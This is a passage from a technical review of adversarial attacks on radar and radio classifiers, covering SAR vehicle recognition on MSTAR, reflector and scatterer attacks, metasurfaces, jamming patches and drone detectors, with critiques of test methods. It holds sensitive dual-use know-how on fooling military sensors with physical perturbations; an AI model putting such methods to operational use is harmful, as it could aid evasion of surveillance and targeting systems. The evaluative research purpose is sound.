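Liu and colleagues applied the idea to radio and transmitted the result in a 10-by-7-metre laboratory. They attacked a network that predicts how a signal will change on its way from a base station to a phone, so that the station can aim its antennas. The attacker didn't synchronise with either device, and designed the perturbation by averaging over random phase, delay and noise. The attack cut spectral efficiency, the data rate per unit of bandwidth, by 27%. A universal perturbation designed without regard to the path cut it by 14%, compared with 13% for Gaussian noise, so it lost almost all the benefit of its design in transmission.

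Most of the improvement came from modelling the attacker's own channel, which the attacker had measured by listening to the base station. Such an attack is harder against a receiver that never transmits. Liu and colleagues also expect a single-antenna attacker to have less influence on a receiver with more antennas.

### A radar test without synchronisation

In *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, Guesmi and Alouani measured how much a timing error alone can matter. They used a short-range radar, of the kind proposed for vehicles, that sends pulses lasting a few nanoseconds and recognises obstacles from the shape of the echo. They recorded echoes from cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams outdoors over three months in varying weather. A small convolutional network trained on 800 echoes classified 99.3% of the 294 test echoes correctly.

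The attacker knew the network completely. With perfect timing and the change to any sample limited to 0.002, projected gradient descent succeeded on 87% of echoes. When the researchers shifted each perturbation by a random time, the success rate fell to 1%. At larger limits, it fell by at least 61%. That figure is apparently in percentage points, like the other changes they report.

Even a slight shift is so damaging because the radar works at 3 to 4 GHz and takes 7.69 billion samples a second. One sample lasts 0.13 nanoseconds, which is nearly half a cycle at those frequencies. Delaying the perturbation by one sample, the time a radio wave takes to travel 4 cm, therefore almost reverses the sign of the part within the radar's band.

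Random timing weakened universal perturbations less, reducing their success by 36% at a limit of 0.05. That limit is 25 times the one at which the input-specific attack collapsed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the perturbations being universal and how much from their being stronger.

To handle random timing, Guesmi and Alouani optimised a universal perturbation over random shifts, assuming the attacker broadcasts it in a continuous loop. At a perturbation limit of 0.05, this raised success under random timing by 30% over an ordinary universal perturbation. But much of the new perturbation's power lay outside the radar's usual frequency band, and a filter that passed only that band cut success by 20%. They then restricted the perturbation to the band during optimisation, and it succeeded on 84% of echoes despite both the filter and the random timing.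 Testing the filter against only the earlier perturbation would have made it look like a better defence than it was.

Restricting the band concentrates the attacker's power, which a receiver that monitors its channel can notice more easily. Shorter bursts are harder to notice but mislead the network less often. Training the network on adversarial examples helped against weak perturbations, but not against stronger ones or continuous broadcasts.

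The experiment applied its delays in software to recorded echoes. The paper also reports, without giving numbers, that the attack worked at several distances if the attacker raised the power, and that it failed without a clear line of sight.

Some attackers can synchronise by listening first. A LoRa packet starts with eight identical sections, and Ma and colleagues simulated an attacker who uses two of them to find the timing and then transmits for the rest of the packet. This worked better than broadcasting continuously with random timing, but less well than a perfectly aligned perturbation covering the whole input. With extra power, the attack was nearly as effective as the perfectly aligned one.

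### Reflectors, switchable surfaces and transmitters

This uncertainty varies with the means of attack. Passive objects such as reflectors and coatings only return or absorb the radar's own signal, so they need no synchronisation. Their echo already has the right frequency, and their position sets when it arrives. Phase is harder to control, because at a 3 cm wavelength, moving a reflector less than a centimetre towards the radar shifts its echo's phase by half a cycle.

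Reactive surfaces change how they reflect while the radar is observing them. Lemeire and colleagues class them as passive because they emit no signal, and note that the technology is still developing. An active transmitter is the most flexible option, but it is subject to every difficulty in the equation above.

| Means | What it can change | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Reflector | Adds a strong echo where it stands | Adapt once in place; work where the radar's signal doesn't reach |
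| Coating or absorber | Weakens the echo of an existing surface | Create a new bright point elsewhere |
| Reactive surface | Varies the strength or phase of its echo over time | Return more energy than it receives |
| Transmitter | Chooses waveform, power and timing within its hardware's limits | Stay silent; be sure of its phase at the receiver |

Simulations can easily break physical limits. According to Lemeire and colleagues, one earlier SAR attack allowed bright points inside the target's radar shadow, where a real reflector would receive no signal to reflect.

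### Five levels of evidence

Published attacks differ in how much of the path the perturbation really travelled. Five levels cover the range:

| Level | What the experimenters do | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Altered stored data | Add the perturbation to a file or to the classifier's input | The whole path |
| 2. Simulated physics | Calculate delays, echoes or image formation in software | Whether the model matches reality |
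| 3. Cable or hardware loop | Send the perturbation through real converters, amplifiers and filters | Antennas, propagation and movement |
| 4. Laboratory transmission | Send it through air or water at short range | Realistic distances, surroundings and targets |
| 5. Field trial | Attack a working sensor under operating conditions | Other sensors, places and conditions |

A test's level depends on the path the perturbation takes, not the path of the clean signal. The attack by Ma and colleagues is therefore at level 1, even though they recorded signals from real radios. A test at a higher level isn't automatically better, because it can still lack controls or use too few signals.

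The word "physical" in a title or abstract is a poor guide to the level. For SAR, Lemeire and colleagues observe that researchers commonly use "physical adversarial attacks" for methods that exist only in simulation, at level 2. They use the term themselves for attacks with physically achievable parameters, but state that all evaluations in the field are simulated. Guesmi and Alouani also call their perturbations physical adversarial examples, although the results they give in figures come from software.

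In *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, Ruan, Cui and colleagues (2024) call an attack "pseudo-physical" if it imitates radar scattering but alters only the finished image. A physical attack must change the target's response or the echo. They classify attacks by design, so one that changes the echo only in simulation still counts as physical.

The problem extends beyond SAR. *Replicating the Signature* (2026), a paper on imitating a radio's fingerprint, criticises earlier work on fooling fingerprinting systems for relying on simulation and leaving the effects of hardware and the radio channel largely unexplored.

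Level 4 results exist for radio. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, attacked five networks that detect drones from their radio transmissions. They optimised one perturbation over random time shifts, using surrogate models of all five types, and broadcast it in an office from a separate transmitter. With the drone 3 to 7 metres from the receiver, the networks missed between 0.2% and 9.6% of its signals without the attack. Under attack, they missed at least 99% in 11 of the 15 combinations of network and distance, and 71.5% in the combination where the attack was least successful. The networks still detected most signals from other drones.

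The test leaves some doubt about how much of this effect came from the perturbation's design. Gazit and colleagues compared it with random noise only in software, where noise had almost no effect, and didn't report transmitting noise at the same power. They also measured success differently in the software and transmitted tests, so their figures don't show how much of the effect was lost in transmission. The drones were switched on but idle, and stayed at fixed distances.

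Evidence at level 5 is much scarcer. RAND's desert test of printed patterns came close to that level for cameras, but at the end of 2025 there was no equivalent test for SAR.

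## Radar images (SAR): tests that alter the pixels

In most published attacks on SAR classifiers, researchers take vehicle images from the MSTAR data set, train a network that classifies about 99% of them correctly, add a perturbation to the finished images and count the errors. This is level 1 evidence because the perturbation never passes through a radar.

The MSTAR dataset comes from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, a defence research agency. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) gives its resolution as 0.3 m and its image size as 128 × 128 pixels. Its ten classes are Soviet tanks, troop carriers, artillery and support vehicles. In the usual test, the network trains on images taken with the radar pointed down at 17° and must recognise the same classes in images taken at 15°.

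Metal corners and edges on a vehicle reflect strongly and appear as bright points. The vehicle also casts a dark shadow behind it, where the radar's signal doesn't reach the ground. The rest of the image is background, called clutter. Its grain, called speckle, arises because each pixel adds up echoes from many small objects, such as blades of grass, and these echoes reinforce each other in some pixels and cancel in others. In a single-pass image of a uniform field, speckle typically varies the power by 5 to 6 dB from pixel to pixel.

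### What a limit of eight grey levels means

Attacks on photo classifiers often change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels out of 255, which people hardly notice. Some SAR papers use the same limit, but the change in echo strength it allows depends on how software converted the echoes into grey levels.

Suppose the image uses a logarithmic scale on which the levels from 0 to 255 span 50 dB. One level is then 50/255, or about 0.2 dB, and eight levels are about 1.6 dB. That is true at every pixel, shadows included, so the attacker may multiply the power of any pixel by about 1.4. If the levels are proportional to amplitude instead, eight levels are a tiny change to a bright point and a huge one to a shadow:

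| Pixel | Strength relative to the brightest | Eight levels on the logarithmic scale | Eight levels on a linear amplitude scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright point | 0 dB | 1.6 dB | 0.3 dB |
| Grass | −20 dB | 1.6 dB | 2.4 dB |
| Shadow | −40 dB | 1.6 dB | 12 dB |

(The brightest pixel can only become darker, while the figures for the other two are for an increase.)

Neither scale corresponds to a limit on the attacker's power. To raise a pixel by 1.6 dB, an extra echo must have 20% of that pixel's amplitude and the same phase. If its phase is a quarter turn off, the pixel rises by only 0.2 dB. The echo needed at the bright point is 10,000 times as powerful as the one needed in the shadow, where a reflector can't produce any echo.

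Papers also prepare their images differently. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) takes the logarithm of the MSTAR images and stretches each image's contrast separately, so one grey level represents a different number of decibels in each image. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used the official conversion tool, which scales the amplitude linearly and then brightens the vehicle and some background points. They found that this brightening made one network rely less on the background. Two papers that use the same limit of 8/255 may therefore have tested quite different perturbations and classifiers.

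### How much of the score comes from the background

A network can do well on MSTAR using only the terrain around the vehicle. Shaya blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of every training and test image, leaving a frame of terrain 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the vehicle type 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It scored 99.1% on whole images and 98.5% when given only a 64-pixel square around the vehicle. Either the vehicle or the terrain is enough for a high score, so the score doesn't show which one a network uses.

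Radar researchers have warned about this since 2004, according to Shaya. All the MSTAR scenes are flat grassland, but Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect its echo. The ratio of vehicle brightness to background brightness also differs between classes, in the same way in the training and test images.

Li and colleagues measured how much the vehicle, shadow and background each contribute to a decision. They used the Shapley value, which is the average amount that adding a region raises the correct class's score, across all combinations of the other regions. The background's share ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks and was larger than the vehicle's in four of them. When they randomised the brightness of the background relative to the vehicle, the background's share fell, but large networks still used its texture.

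Classifiers trained on newer data still rely on the background. On ATRNet-STAR, Shaya's network scored 63.3% with the vehicle blanked out, compared with 2.5% for guessing. When Shaya trained it on two simple scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones, it scored 22.8% on whole images and 30.8% on the vehicle alone, so the background had become misleading. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, relied on the background even more.

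This complicates any attack test, because a perturbation can succeed by altering the grass around the vehicle. In *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) perturbed one region at a time, using one network as the surrogate and seven others as targets. Perturbations of the background misled the targets 33.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the shadow and 4.9% for the vehicle. Kim, Han and colleagues suggest that a perturbation of the vehicle fits the surrogate too closely to work on other networks. But the background also covers far more pixels, so the same limit per pixel allows a much larger total perturbation there. A test that gave each region the same total perturbation would separate the two explanations. The vehicle, where perturbations were least effective, is also the easiest part for a real attacker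 to alter.

### An attack that moves pixels

*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) warps the image instead of adding a pattern to it. It divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid with a control point in the middle of each cell. The central cell holds the vehicle and the other eight hold background. Moving a control point also moves the pixels around it, according to a smooth interpolation formula called a thin-plate spline. The attack follows the gradient, as projected gradient descent does, but adjusts the positions of the nine points. To reduce noise, it averages the gradient over several warped copies of the image and carries over part of the previous step. The central point may move only slightly, but the other eight may move further.

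The attacker controls only 18 numbers, two coordinates for each of nine points, whereas an attack on every pixel of a 128 × 128 image controls 16,384. An attacker with full knowledge of the network still achieved an average fooling rate of 78.6% across eight networks, with a range of 70.6% to 85.9%. The networks' clean accuracy was between 96% and 99.7%. The best of eight other attacks averaged a fooling rate of 74.1%.

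That lead depends on how strong the other attacks were allowed to be, and the paper doesn't state their pixel limit. It was probably about 7 grey levels, the typical change implied by the similarity score for the fast gradient sign method, which changes nearly every pixel by the full limit. A higher limit could have reversed the ranking. The warped images did resemble the originals more closely on two of three similarity measures, but on one of those the difference was very small.

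Adversarial training with ordinary pixel perturbations cut the warping attack's success rate on one network from 81.7% to 63.0%. The other attacks succeeded at most 50.4% of the time on the same network after this training. A tester who tries only attacks that add patterns to the image would therefore overestimate the network's robustness.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the networks' reliance on background, and show heat maps that mostly highlight the terrain. The attack itself is weaker evidence for this than Shaya's blanked-out images. A thin-plate spline spreads each movement across the whole image, so shifting the background also bends the vehicle a little, and the attack generally succeeded more often when they also loosened the limit on moving the vehicle. They also don't report the effect of random warps of the same size.

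### Building attacks that transfer

All of those fooling rates assume that the attacker has the classifier. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *TAN*, designed their Transferable Adversarial Network for an attacker who has only a surrogate. It trains two networks against each other. A generator G turns a clean image x into an adversarial one, x̃ = G(x), in a single step. An attenuator A then tries to undo the damage. The generator minimises

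w₁ · ℓ(x̃) + w₂ · ℓ(A(x̃)) + w₃ · ‖x̃ − x‖

where ℓ = −log(1 − p) and p is the probability that the surrogate gives to the correct label. The first term rewards fooling the surrogate, the second rewards fooling it even after the attenuator has done its work, and the third keeps the perturbation small. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the balance. The attenuator learns to restore the correct label without spoiling clean images. Du and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation able to survive this depends less on the details of one surrogate.

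They tried six networks on MSTAR, each in turn as the surrogate, with clean accuracies between 96% and 99%. Averaging their results over the five other networks gives the following comparison with an older attack, a version of the fast gradient sign method that takes several steps with momentum:

| Surrogate | Accuracy of the others under TAN | Accuracy of the others under the older attack |
|---|---|---|
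| DenseNet121 | 9% | 19% |
| ResNet50 | 10% | 20% |
| GoogLeNet | 15% | 26% |
| InceptionV3 | 15% | 34% |
| MobileNet | 15% | 59% |
| ShuffleNet | 20% | 65% |

With the older attack, the choice of surrogate mattered most. A tester who used only ShuffleNet as the surrogate would have thought these classifiers fairly robust. Reflector attacks also depend on the surrogate. In simulations by Lemeire and colleagues, the attacks built on most surrogates were weaker against other models.

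Later attacks transfer to a wider range of models. *MAS-PD* (2025) uses vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, as surrogates to attack convolutional networks. It reports an average success rate of 67.1%, compared with less than 40% for other methods. *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR* (Su, Quan and Cai, 2025) combines several surrogates with random changes to the image and cuts average accuracy to 9%. With a setting that balances attack strength against resemblance to the original, and a limit of about 8 grey levels, accuracy was 28.8%.

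In most such experiments, the surrogate learns from the same measured images as its target. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) object that armed forces protect those images closely. They gave their attacker only synthetic images, computed from models of the vehicles, and tested the perturbations on eleven networks trained on measured images. With a limit of 16 grey levels, using synthetic rather than measured images reduced the best average success rate from 79.5% to 42.5%, and the rate for ordinary projected gradient descent from 51.9% to 25.0%.

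The attacker in the main experiments still knew a lot, because each synthetic image matched a measured one in vehicle and viewing angle. Peng and colleagues argue that an opponent could work out the angle, frequency and resolution from intelligence and intercepted signals. They also developed a way to improve the surrogate without measured data, and *Enhancing SAR ATR Systems Resistance to S2M Attacks* (2025) reports further gains, so 42.5% is not an upper limit.

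### Does it matter that the attacker needs the image file?

As RAND's study argued, an intruder who can edit the finished image could do more destructive things, such as deleting the vehicle. A small perturbation would have only the narrow advantage that an analyst who looked at the image would see nothing missing.

These changes are hard to produce for an attacker who can't edit the image directly. Perturbing every pixel would require an echo of the right strength and phase in each of thousands of cells. Zhang and colleagues call a physical version of their warp "challenging" and suggest deceptive jamming as a possible way to produce it. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) distinguishes attacks on individual pixels from those that model how a target scatters radar signals. The latter are closer to something an attacker could build.

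Pixel tests remain useful for measuring sensitivity. If two classifiers receive identically prepared images and one fails when pixels change by 2 grey levels while the other withstands changes of 8, the first is less tolerant of small changes, whatever their source. The tests also supply images for adversarial training. A defender can run Peng and colleagues' attack under better conditions than any opponent because the defender has full knowledge of the vehicles, the radar and the classifier.

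Tests that alter the pixels give a worst case only for changes within the chosen limit. On the 50 dB scale above, a reflector that makes a patch of grass as bright as the strongest point on the vehicle raises those pixels by 20 dB, or 102 grey levels. A test with a limit of 8 grey levels doesn't include such a change, so a classifier could pass it and still fail against one reflector. Another classifier might fail the test because of a pattern that no radar could record.

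### Errors to look for

**The same vehicles and terrain in training and testing.** Du and colleagues list a single serial number for each class, so their networks were trained and tested on the same ten vehicles, with only 2° between the training and test viewing angles. Zhang and colleagues divided MSTAR at random, which is worse because, as Shaya points out, views of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random division puts them in both the training and test sets. The standard division of ATRNet-STAR is also random. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) note in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* that researchers also know the MSTAR test images in advance and can tune their methods to them.

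Results from such a test may not carry over to other viewing conditions, which can lower accuracy even without an attack. When Shaya tested networks on ATRNet-STAR, accuracy averaged 57% at depression angles 15° from the nearest training angle and 26% at 45°.

Zhang and colleagues don't report whether their grey levels are linear or logarithmic, how many decibels the levels span, or whether they adjusted the contrast before or after applying the perturbation. A paper needs to state all three. The order matters because adjusting the contrast afterwards can enlarge or shrink the perturbation.

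*Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 studies of attacks on SAR images. Thirteen used the MSTAR dataset, and five tried the attack on only one type of network. Du's results show how much a conclusion can depend on the type of network tested. Testers can detect whether a classifier relies on the background with two extra training runs, one on images without the vehicle and one on images without the background. Shaya recommends publishing both accuracies beside the usual one.

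## Radar images (SAR): tests that alter the scene or the signal

An attacker who can't edit the image file can still change the echoes the radar uses to form the image. In simulations of these attacks, the attacker optimises physical quantities, such as an object's position or reflectivity, instead of pixel values. These simulations provide level 2 evidence.

### Why a 30 cm reflector matters

Radar engineers measure the strength of an echo by its radar cross-section, the cross-sectional area of a large metal sphere that would return the same power. For a corner reflector with triangular plates, the standard formula for the peak value is

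σ = 4πa⁴ / (3λ²)

where a is the length of the edges at which the plates meet and λ is the wavelength. The MSTAR radar worked at 9.6 GHz, a wavelength of 3.12 cm. A reflector with 30 cm edges therefore has a peak cross-section of

σ = 4π × 0.3⁴ / (3 × 0.0312²) ≈ 35 m²

The opening of this reflector has an area of about 0.08 m², but a sphere with the same echo would be 6.7 m across. A sphere scatters the radar's energy in all directions, but the reflector sends rays that bounce off all three plates back toward the radar. These rays all travel the same distance, so their echoes add up in phase.

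An MSTAR pixel covers about 0.09 m² of ground. If each square metre of grass has a cross-section of 0.05 m², the reflector's echo is nearly 8,000 times as strong as that of a grass pixel, a difference of 39 dB. A pixel test that limits changes to eight grey levels on the 50 dB scale allows a difference of only 1.6 dB.

The cross-section grows with the fourth power of the edge length, so a reflector with 15 cm edges reaches only 2.2 m². Square plates give nine times the cross-section of triangular plates with the same edge length, or about 310 m² for 30 cm edges. A paper that gives the size of a reflector therefore also needs to give its shape.

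### From an object to a change in the image

The simulation first uses the positions of the radar and the object to calculate the angle at which the signal arrives and the distance it travels for each pulse.

The next step is to calculate the reflected field. For a corner reflector, Lemeire and colleagues add up the fields from 15 paths: three with one bounce, six with two and six with three. The total depends on the viewing angle, and one reflector gives a strong return over about 90° of azimuth, the compass direction from which the radar views it.

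The echo is then a weakened copy of the transmitted pulse, delayed by the time the signal takes to travel to the object and back. As the aircraft flies past, the distance changes slightly from pulse to pulse, and so does the phase. For a small object at position (x, y), the echo at frequency f and viewing direction φ is approximately

E(f, φ) = A · exp( −j · (4πf/c) · (x cos φ + y sin φ) )

where A is its strength and c the speed of light. The last bracket is the object's distance along the line of sight, measured from the centre of the scene.

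Image formation recovers the object's position from these phases. With MSTAR's bandwidth of 591 MHz, moving the object 25 cm away from the radar adds one full turn to the phase difference between the lowest and highest frequencies. Moving it sideways changes how the phase varies with viewing direction. A Fourier transform converts both patterns into a position, where the object appears as a bright spot with fainter sidelobes. A small object always produces roughly this shape, whereas a pixel attack can create any pattern.

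### Scatterers fitted to one image

At high frequencies, a vehicle's echo is approximately the sum of echoes from a limited number of scattering centres, such as corners, edges and curved surfaces. An attacker can add artificial scattering centres. The earliest attempt that Peng, Peng and colleagues knew of when they wrote *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) dates from 2021. It fooled a simple two-class classifier 42% of the time.

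Peng and colleagues described each added scatterer with seven numbers: its strength, two coordinates, length, orientation, and how its echo varies with frequency and angle. Their attack starts from 100 random candidates on the vehicle or in its shadow. It then follows the gradient in steps of random length and accepts about half of the steps that fail to increase the loss, so that the search doesn't get stuck. No added scatterer may be brighter than the brightest point in the image.

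In tests on 1,000 MSTAR images that eight networks had all classified correctly, the attack's average fooling rate was 53.7% with one scatterer, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three. Three scatterers designed using one network fooled the others only 25.7% of the time on average.

These perturbations survive image processing much better than most pixel patterns. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, reduced the fooling rate for one scatterer from 53.7% to 40.1%. For projected gradient descent with the same average change per pixel, it reduced the rate from 42.4% to 3.1%. Smoothing the image is therefore a poor defence against reflectors, even if it looks effective in a pixel test.

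In a smaller test, a single scatterer succeeded 45.6% of the time when it started on the vehicle or in the vehicle's shadow, compared with 20.9% when it started in the background. The background was the most effective region in the pixel tests of Kim, Han and colleagues, but a scatterer can't spread its effect over thousands of background pixels.

The method's main weakness is that it chooses new scatterers for every image. If the radar views the same tank from a slightly different direction in the next image, the attack may put the scatterers somewhere else, but real reflectors stay in place. The 87.2% therefore applies to an attacker who knows the viewing angle and can rearrange the reflectors before each pass.

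The simulation also simplifies the addition of echoes by ignoring their relative phase. Peng and colleagues take the magnitude of the scatterer's image first and then add it to the clean image. They justify this by the linearity of the Fourier transform, but taking the magnitude isn't linear. Suppose a scatterer has an amplitude of 0.5:

| Amplitude of the clean pixel | Result when magnitudes are added | Possible results when phase counts |
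|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (grass) | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 1.0 (bright point on the vehicle) | 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The simplification makes little difference on grass. On a bright part of the vehicle, however, a real scatterer could halve the pixel's amplitude, while the simulated one always increases it.

### Keeping the scatterers on the vehicle

*Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) allowed scatterers only on the vehicle itself. A reflector in the vehicle's shadow would have almost no effect, and the shadow moves when the radar's direction changes. Reflectors attached to the vehicle can also travel with it.

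A score added to the attacker's objective enforces this rule. The score is at its maximum everywhere on the vehicle and falls steeply outside it. While a scatterer is on the vehicle, the score has no effect and the optimiser only tries to increase the classifier's loss. If the scatterer moves off the vehicle, the score drops, which leads the optimiser to move it back.

In simulations on 100 MSTAR images and nine classifiers, the new attack by Ye and colleagues clearly outperformed the one by Peng and colleagues. However, Ye and colleagues deleted every scatterer off the vehicle before scoring either attack. The older attack was not required to keep its scatterers on the vehicle and often puts them in the shadow, so the comparison mostly measures how much that attack loses when those scatterers are removed. Both attacks assume a fixed viewing direction. Both also add magnitudes, a simplification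 that causes the largest errors on the vehicle, where Ye and colleagues place all their scatterers.

### Changing the surface material

An attacker might change how strongly parts of the vehicle reflect instead of adding objects. *SAR-AE-SFP* simulates this with RaySAR, a program that traces radar rays as they bounce around a 3D model made of thousands of small facets. The attack moves each facet's reflection properties towards those of the surrounding ground, which weakens the contrast between the vehicle and the ground. RaySAR can't compute a gradient, so the attack estimates one by changing a batch of facets slightly, simulating the image again and measuring the change in loss.

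The researchers trained a network on simulated images of six vehicles, and it classified all the test images correctly. They then attacked 36 views of each vehicle and compared the result with random changes to the surface:

| Vehicle | Accuracy after random changes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2S1 howitzer | 88.9% | 2.8% |
| BRDM-2 scout car | 100% | 0% |
| BTR-60 troop carrier | 100% | 100% |
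| T-72 tank | 100% | 16.7% |
| ZIL-131 truck | 100% | 13.9% |
| ZSU-23-4 air-defence gun | 100% | 80.6% |

The attack works almost perfectly on some vehicles and not at all on the BTR-60. The researchers suspect that the BTR-60 looks too different from the other vehicles to be mistaken for one of them. The result of a test on a single vehicle type would therefore depend heavily on which type was chosen.

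The attack's success also varies with viewing direction. In tests of the altered T-72 at every degree of azimuth, the average success rate across ten classifiers was 84.2% in one 60° sector and 48.0% in another. Since the classifiers learned only from simulated images, the results don't show how a classifier trained on measured images would respond.

*SAR-PATT* (2024) uses the same simulator but starts from the echoes, using a gradient to find changes in the strength of individual echoes that mislead the classifier. It then looks up the facet that produced each echo and searches for a surface property that would give the new strength. One facet often produces several echoes, so the surface can't reproduce all the planned changes. Through this conversion, the average fooling rate across six networks fell only from 99.0% to 97.9% for a simulated car with many small facets. For a jeep with fewer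 facets, it fell from 77.1% to 67.0%.

The researchers call the second figure in each pair the result "in the physical world", but it comes from a ray-tracing program. They suggest building the altered surfaces with absorbing materials or corner reflectors, but tried neither. Their classifier also had to distinguish simulated images of the car, the jeep and a van from ten classes of measured MSTAR images. It may have learned to recognise the simulated images partly by their artificial texture, which would make the fooling rates hard to apply to real vehicles.

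In an experiment in the survey by Ruan and colleagues, adding a corner reflector to a simulated T-72 caused errors in 12.2% of images, and optimising the roughness of the reflector's surface raised this to 85.6%. The classifier's average scores for "T-72" and "BMP-2" add up to almost exactly one in every test, so it was in effect choosing between two vehicles. *Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that accuracy fell from 100% to 14.4%, which is the same 85.6% error rate. Some of the same people worked on both papers, so this is probably the same experiment rather than an independent confirmation.

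### SAIPAS: reflectors for an unknown viewing angle

*SAIPAS*, which Lemeire and colleagues first released in November 2025 and later revised, looks for one arrangement of reflectors that works from many directions. The standard arrangement has four reflectors with 30 cm edges, pointed 90° apart so that one always faces the radar. The attacker optimises only 13 numbers, which set the reflectors' positions and tilt and the direction of the whole set.

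Lemeire and colleagues attacked AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR images, with complete knowledge of the network. For each of the ten MSTAR vehicles, they selected views roughly 10° apart, searched for the arrangement with the highest average loss over these views, and tested it on the remaining images. They then averaged the fooling rates over the vehicles.

| Arrangement | Average fooling rate |
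|---|---|
| Four reflectors | 69.1% |
| Three reflectors | 40.7% |
| Eight reflectors | 82.2% |
| Four reflectors set at random, still facing 90° apart | 7.4% |
| Four reflectors, designed from views 90° apart | 37.0% |
| One reflector, viewing angle known to within 45° | 47.3% |
| One reflector, viewing angle known exactly | up to 99.2% |

The last row shows how much knowing the angle helped earlier attacks. In that test, the attacker also used the same image to design the arrangement and to score it.

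With three reflectors, a quarter of all azimuths have no reflector facing the radar. If those gaps were the only difference, the fooling rate would have fallen from 69.1% to about 52%. It fell further, to 40.7%, so the gaps don't account for the whole drop.

The random control suggests that the attack's success depends on its design and not merely on adding bright points. But the control is weak because it randomised position and tilt together, so some reflectors will have landed in the grass or pointed away from the radar and would have had little effect. A better control would put well-aimed reflectors at random places on the vehicle. Still, aim alone can't explain the result, because the fooling rate was 59.8% even when Lemeire and colleagues fixed the direction and tilt of all four reflectors and optimised only their positions.

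The result also depends on the search method. With the same number of trials, the fooling rate was 35.0% with Bayesian optimisation, 48.1% and 48.6% with two other methods, and 63.6% with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best arrangements. Further tuning raised the rate to 69.1%. When each reflector was free to face any direction, the rate dropped to 47.3%. The free search includes every arrangement available to the restricted one, so the drop shows that it missed better arrangements. A better search might exceed 69.1%, so a defender shouldn't treat that figure as the worst case.

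**Transfer between models.** Arrangements were usually less effective against models other than the one they were designed on. AConvNet was an exception, as an arrangement designed on it misled AlexNet, an older image network, 76.9% of the time, more often than it misled AConvNet itself. MobileNetV2 was the most resistant target, whichever model the arrangement was designed on.

**Echo strength.** MSTAR images have no absolute scale, so nobody can calculate a reflector's brightness in them from the 35 m² above, or from the larger value for the square plates drawn in the paper. Lemeire and colleagues assumed that a reflector seen from straight in front has half the intensity of a vehicle's brightest pixel, averaged over the vehicles at their brightest angles. This is plausible, but the fooling rate may be sensitive to it. In tests by Peng and colleagues, allowing a scatterer to be 0.5 dB brighter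 than the normal limit raised the average fooling rate from 45.6% to 69.0%. Imaging a reflector of known size with the same radar and settings would replace the assumption with a measurement.

The images used to design and score the attack include some on which the classifier was trained. A classifier is usually more confident on its training images, so this overlap may make the attack look weaker than it is. The test images are also similar to those used to design the attack, which probably makes it look stronger than it is. All the images of a class show one vehicle in one place, and most test views are within about 5° of a view used to design the arrangement, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same arrangement would work on another T-72 parked in another field.

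*SAIPAS* also tests a narrower range of viewing angles than the attack's name, "aspect-angle-invariant", implies. MSTAR covers every azimuth, but the images used for seven of the ten vehicles come from only two depression angles, 15° and 17°. The other three vehicles also have images from 30° and 45°. The claim that the attack works from unknown angles is therefore well tested in azimuth but hardly tested in elevation.

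The simulation leaves out some effects that would matter in the field. In it, signals never bounce between the reflector and the hull, and the vehicle's body never blocks the radar's view of a reflector, although a turret could easily hide one from some directions. The attacker must also know the radar's technical specifications and mount each reflector precisely, and the calculated position may be on top of a hatch or a sensor. If the vehicle moves relative to its background, the arrangement of reflectors is no longer optimal.

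### Surfaces that switch during the observation

Radar image formation adds the echoes from successive pulses on the assumption that the object reflects each pulse in the same way, as a fixed reflector does. A metasurface is a thin, patterned layer that can electronically change the phase of its reflection. If it reverses the phase for every second pulse, the echoes cancel at the surface's true position. Their energy may instead appear elsewhere in the image, where an ordinary object would have produced the same phase pattern.

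Lemeire and colleagues describe two simulated attacks of this kind. SAR-PeGA starts from a universal perturbation designed for the finished image and searches for the sequence of phase changes that most closely reproduces it. MIGAA switches its surface between two states in a regular cycle and calculates the resulting image.

### Removing an echo

All these methods add, weaken or move echoes at the target. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) propose using a jammer to hide ships by subtracting energy. They attack a detector, which draws a box around each ship it finds.

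The Adversarial Attenuation Patch is a pattern that the attacker subtracts from the pixels in a box around a ship. During optimisation, the attack keeps the pattern's average strength at a fixed fraction of the ship's average brightness and clips the pattern's extreme values, so the ship darkens without obvious artefacts.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on 100 images and measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that combines how many ships the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The score fell from 97.9 (96.7 elsewhere in the paper) to 37.2. The detector missed 41% of ships, up from 4%, and false alarms rose from about one per 23 images to one per image.

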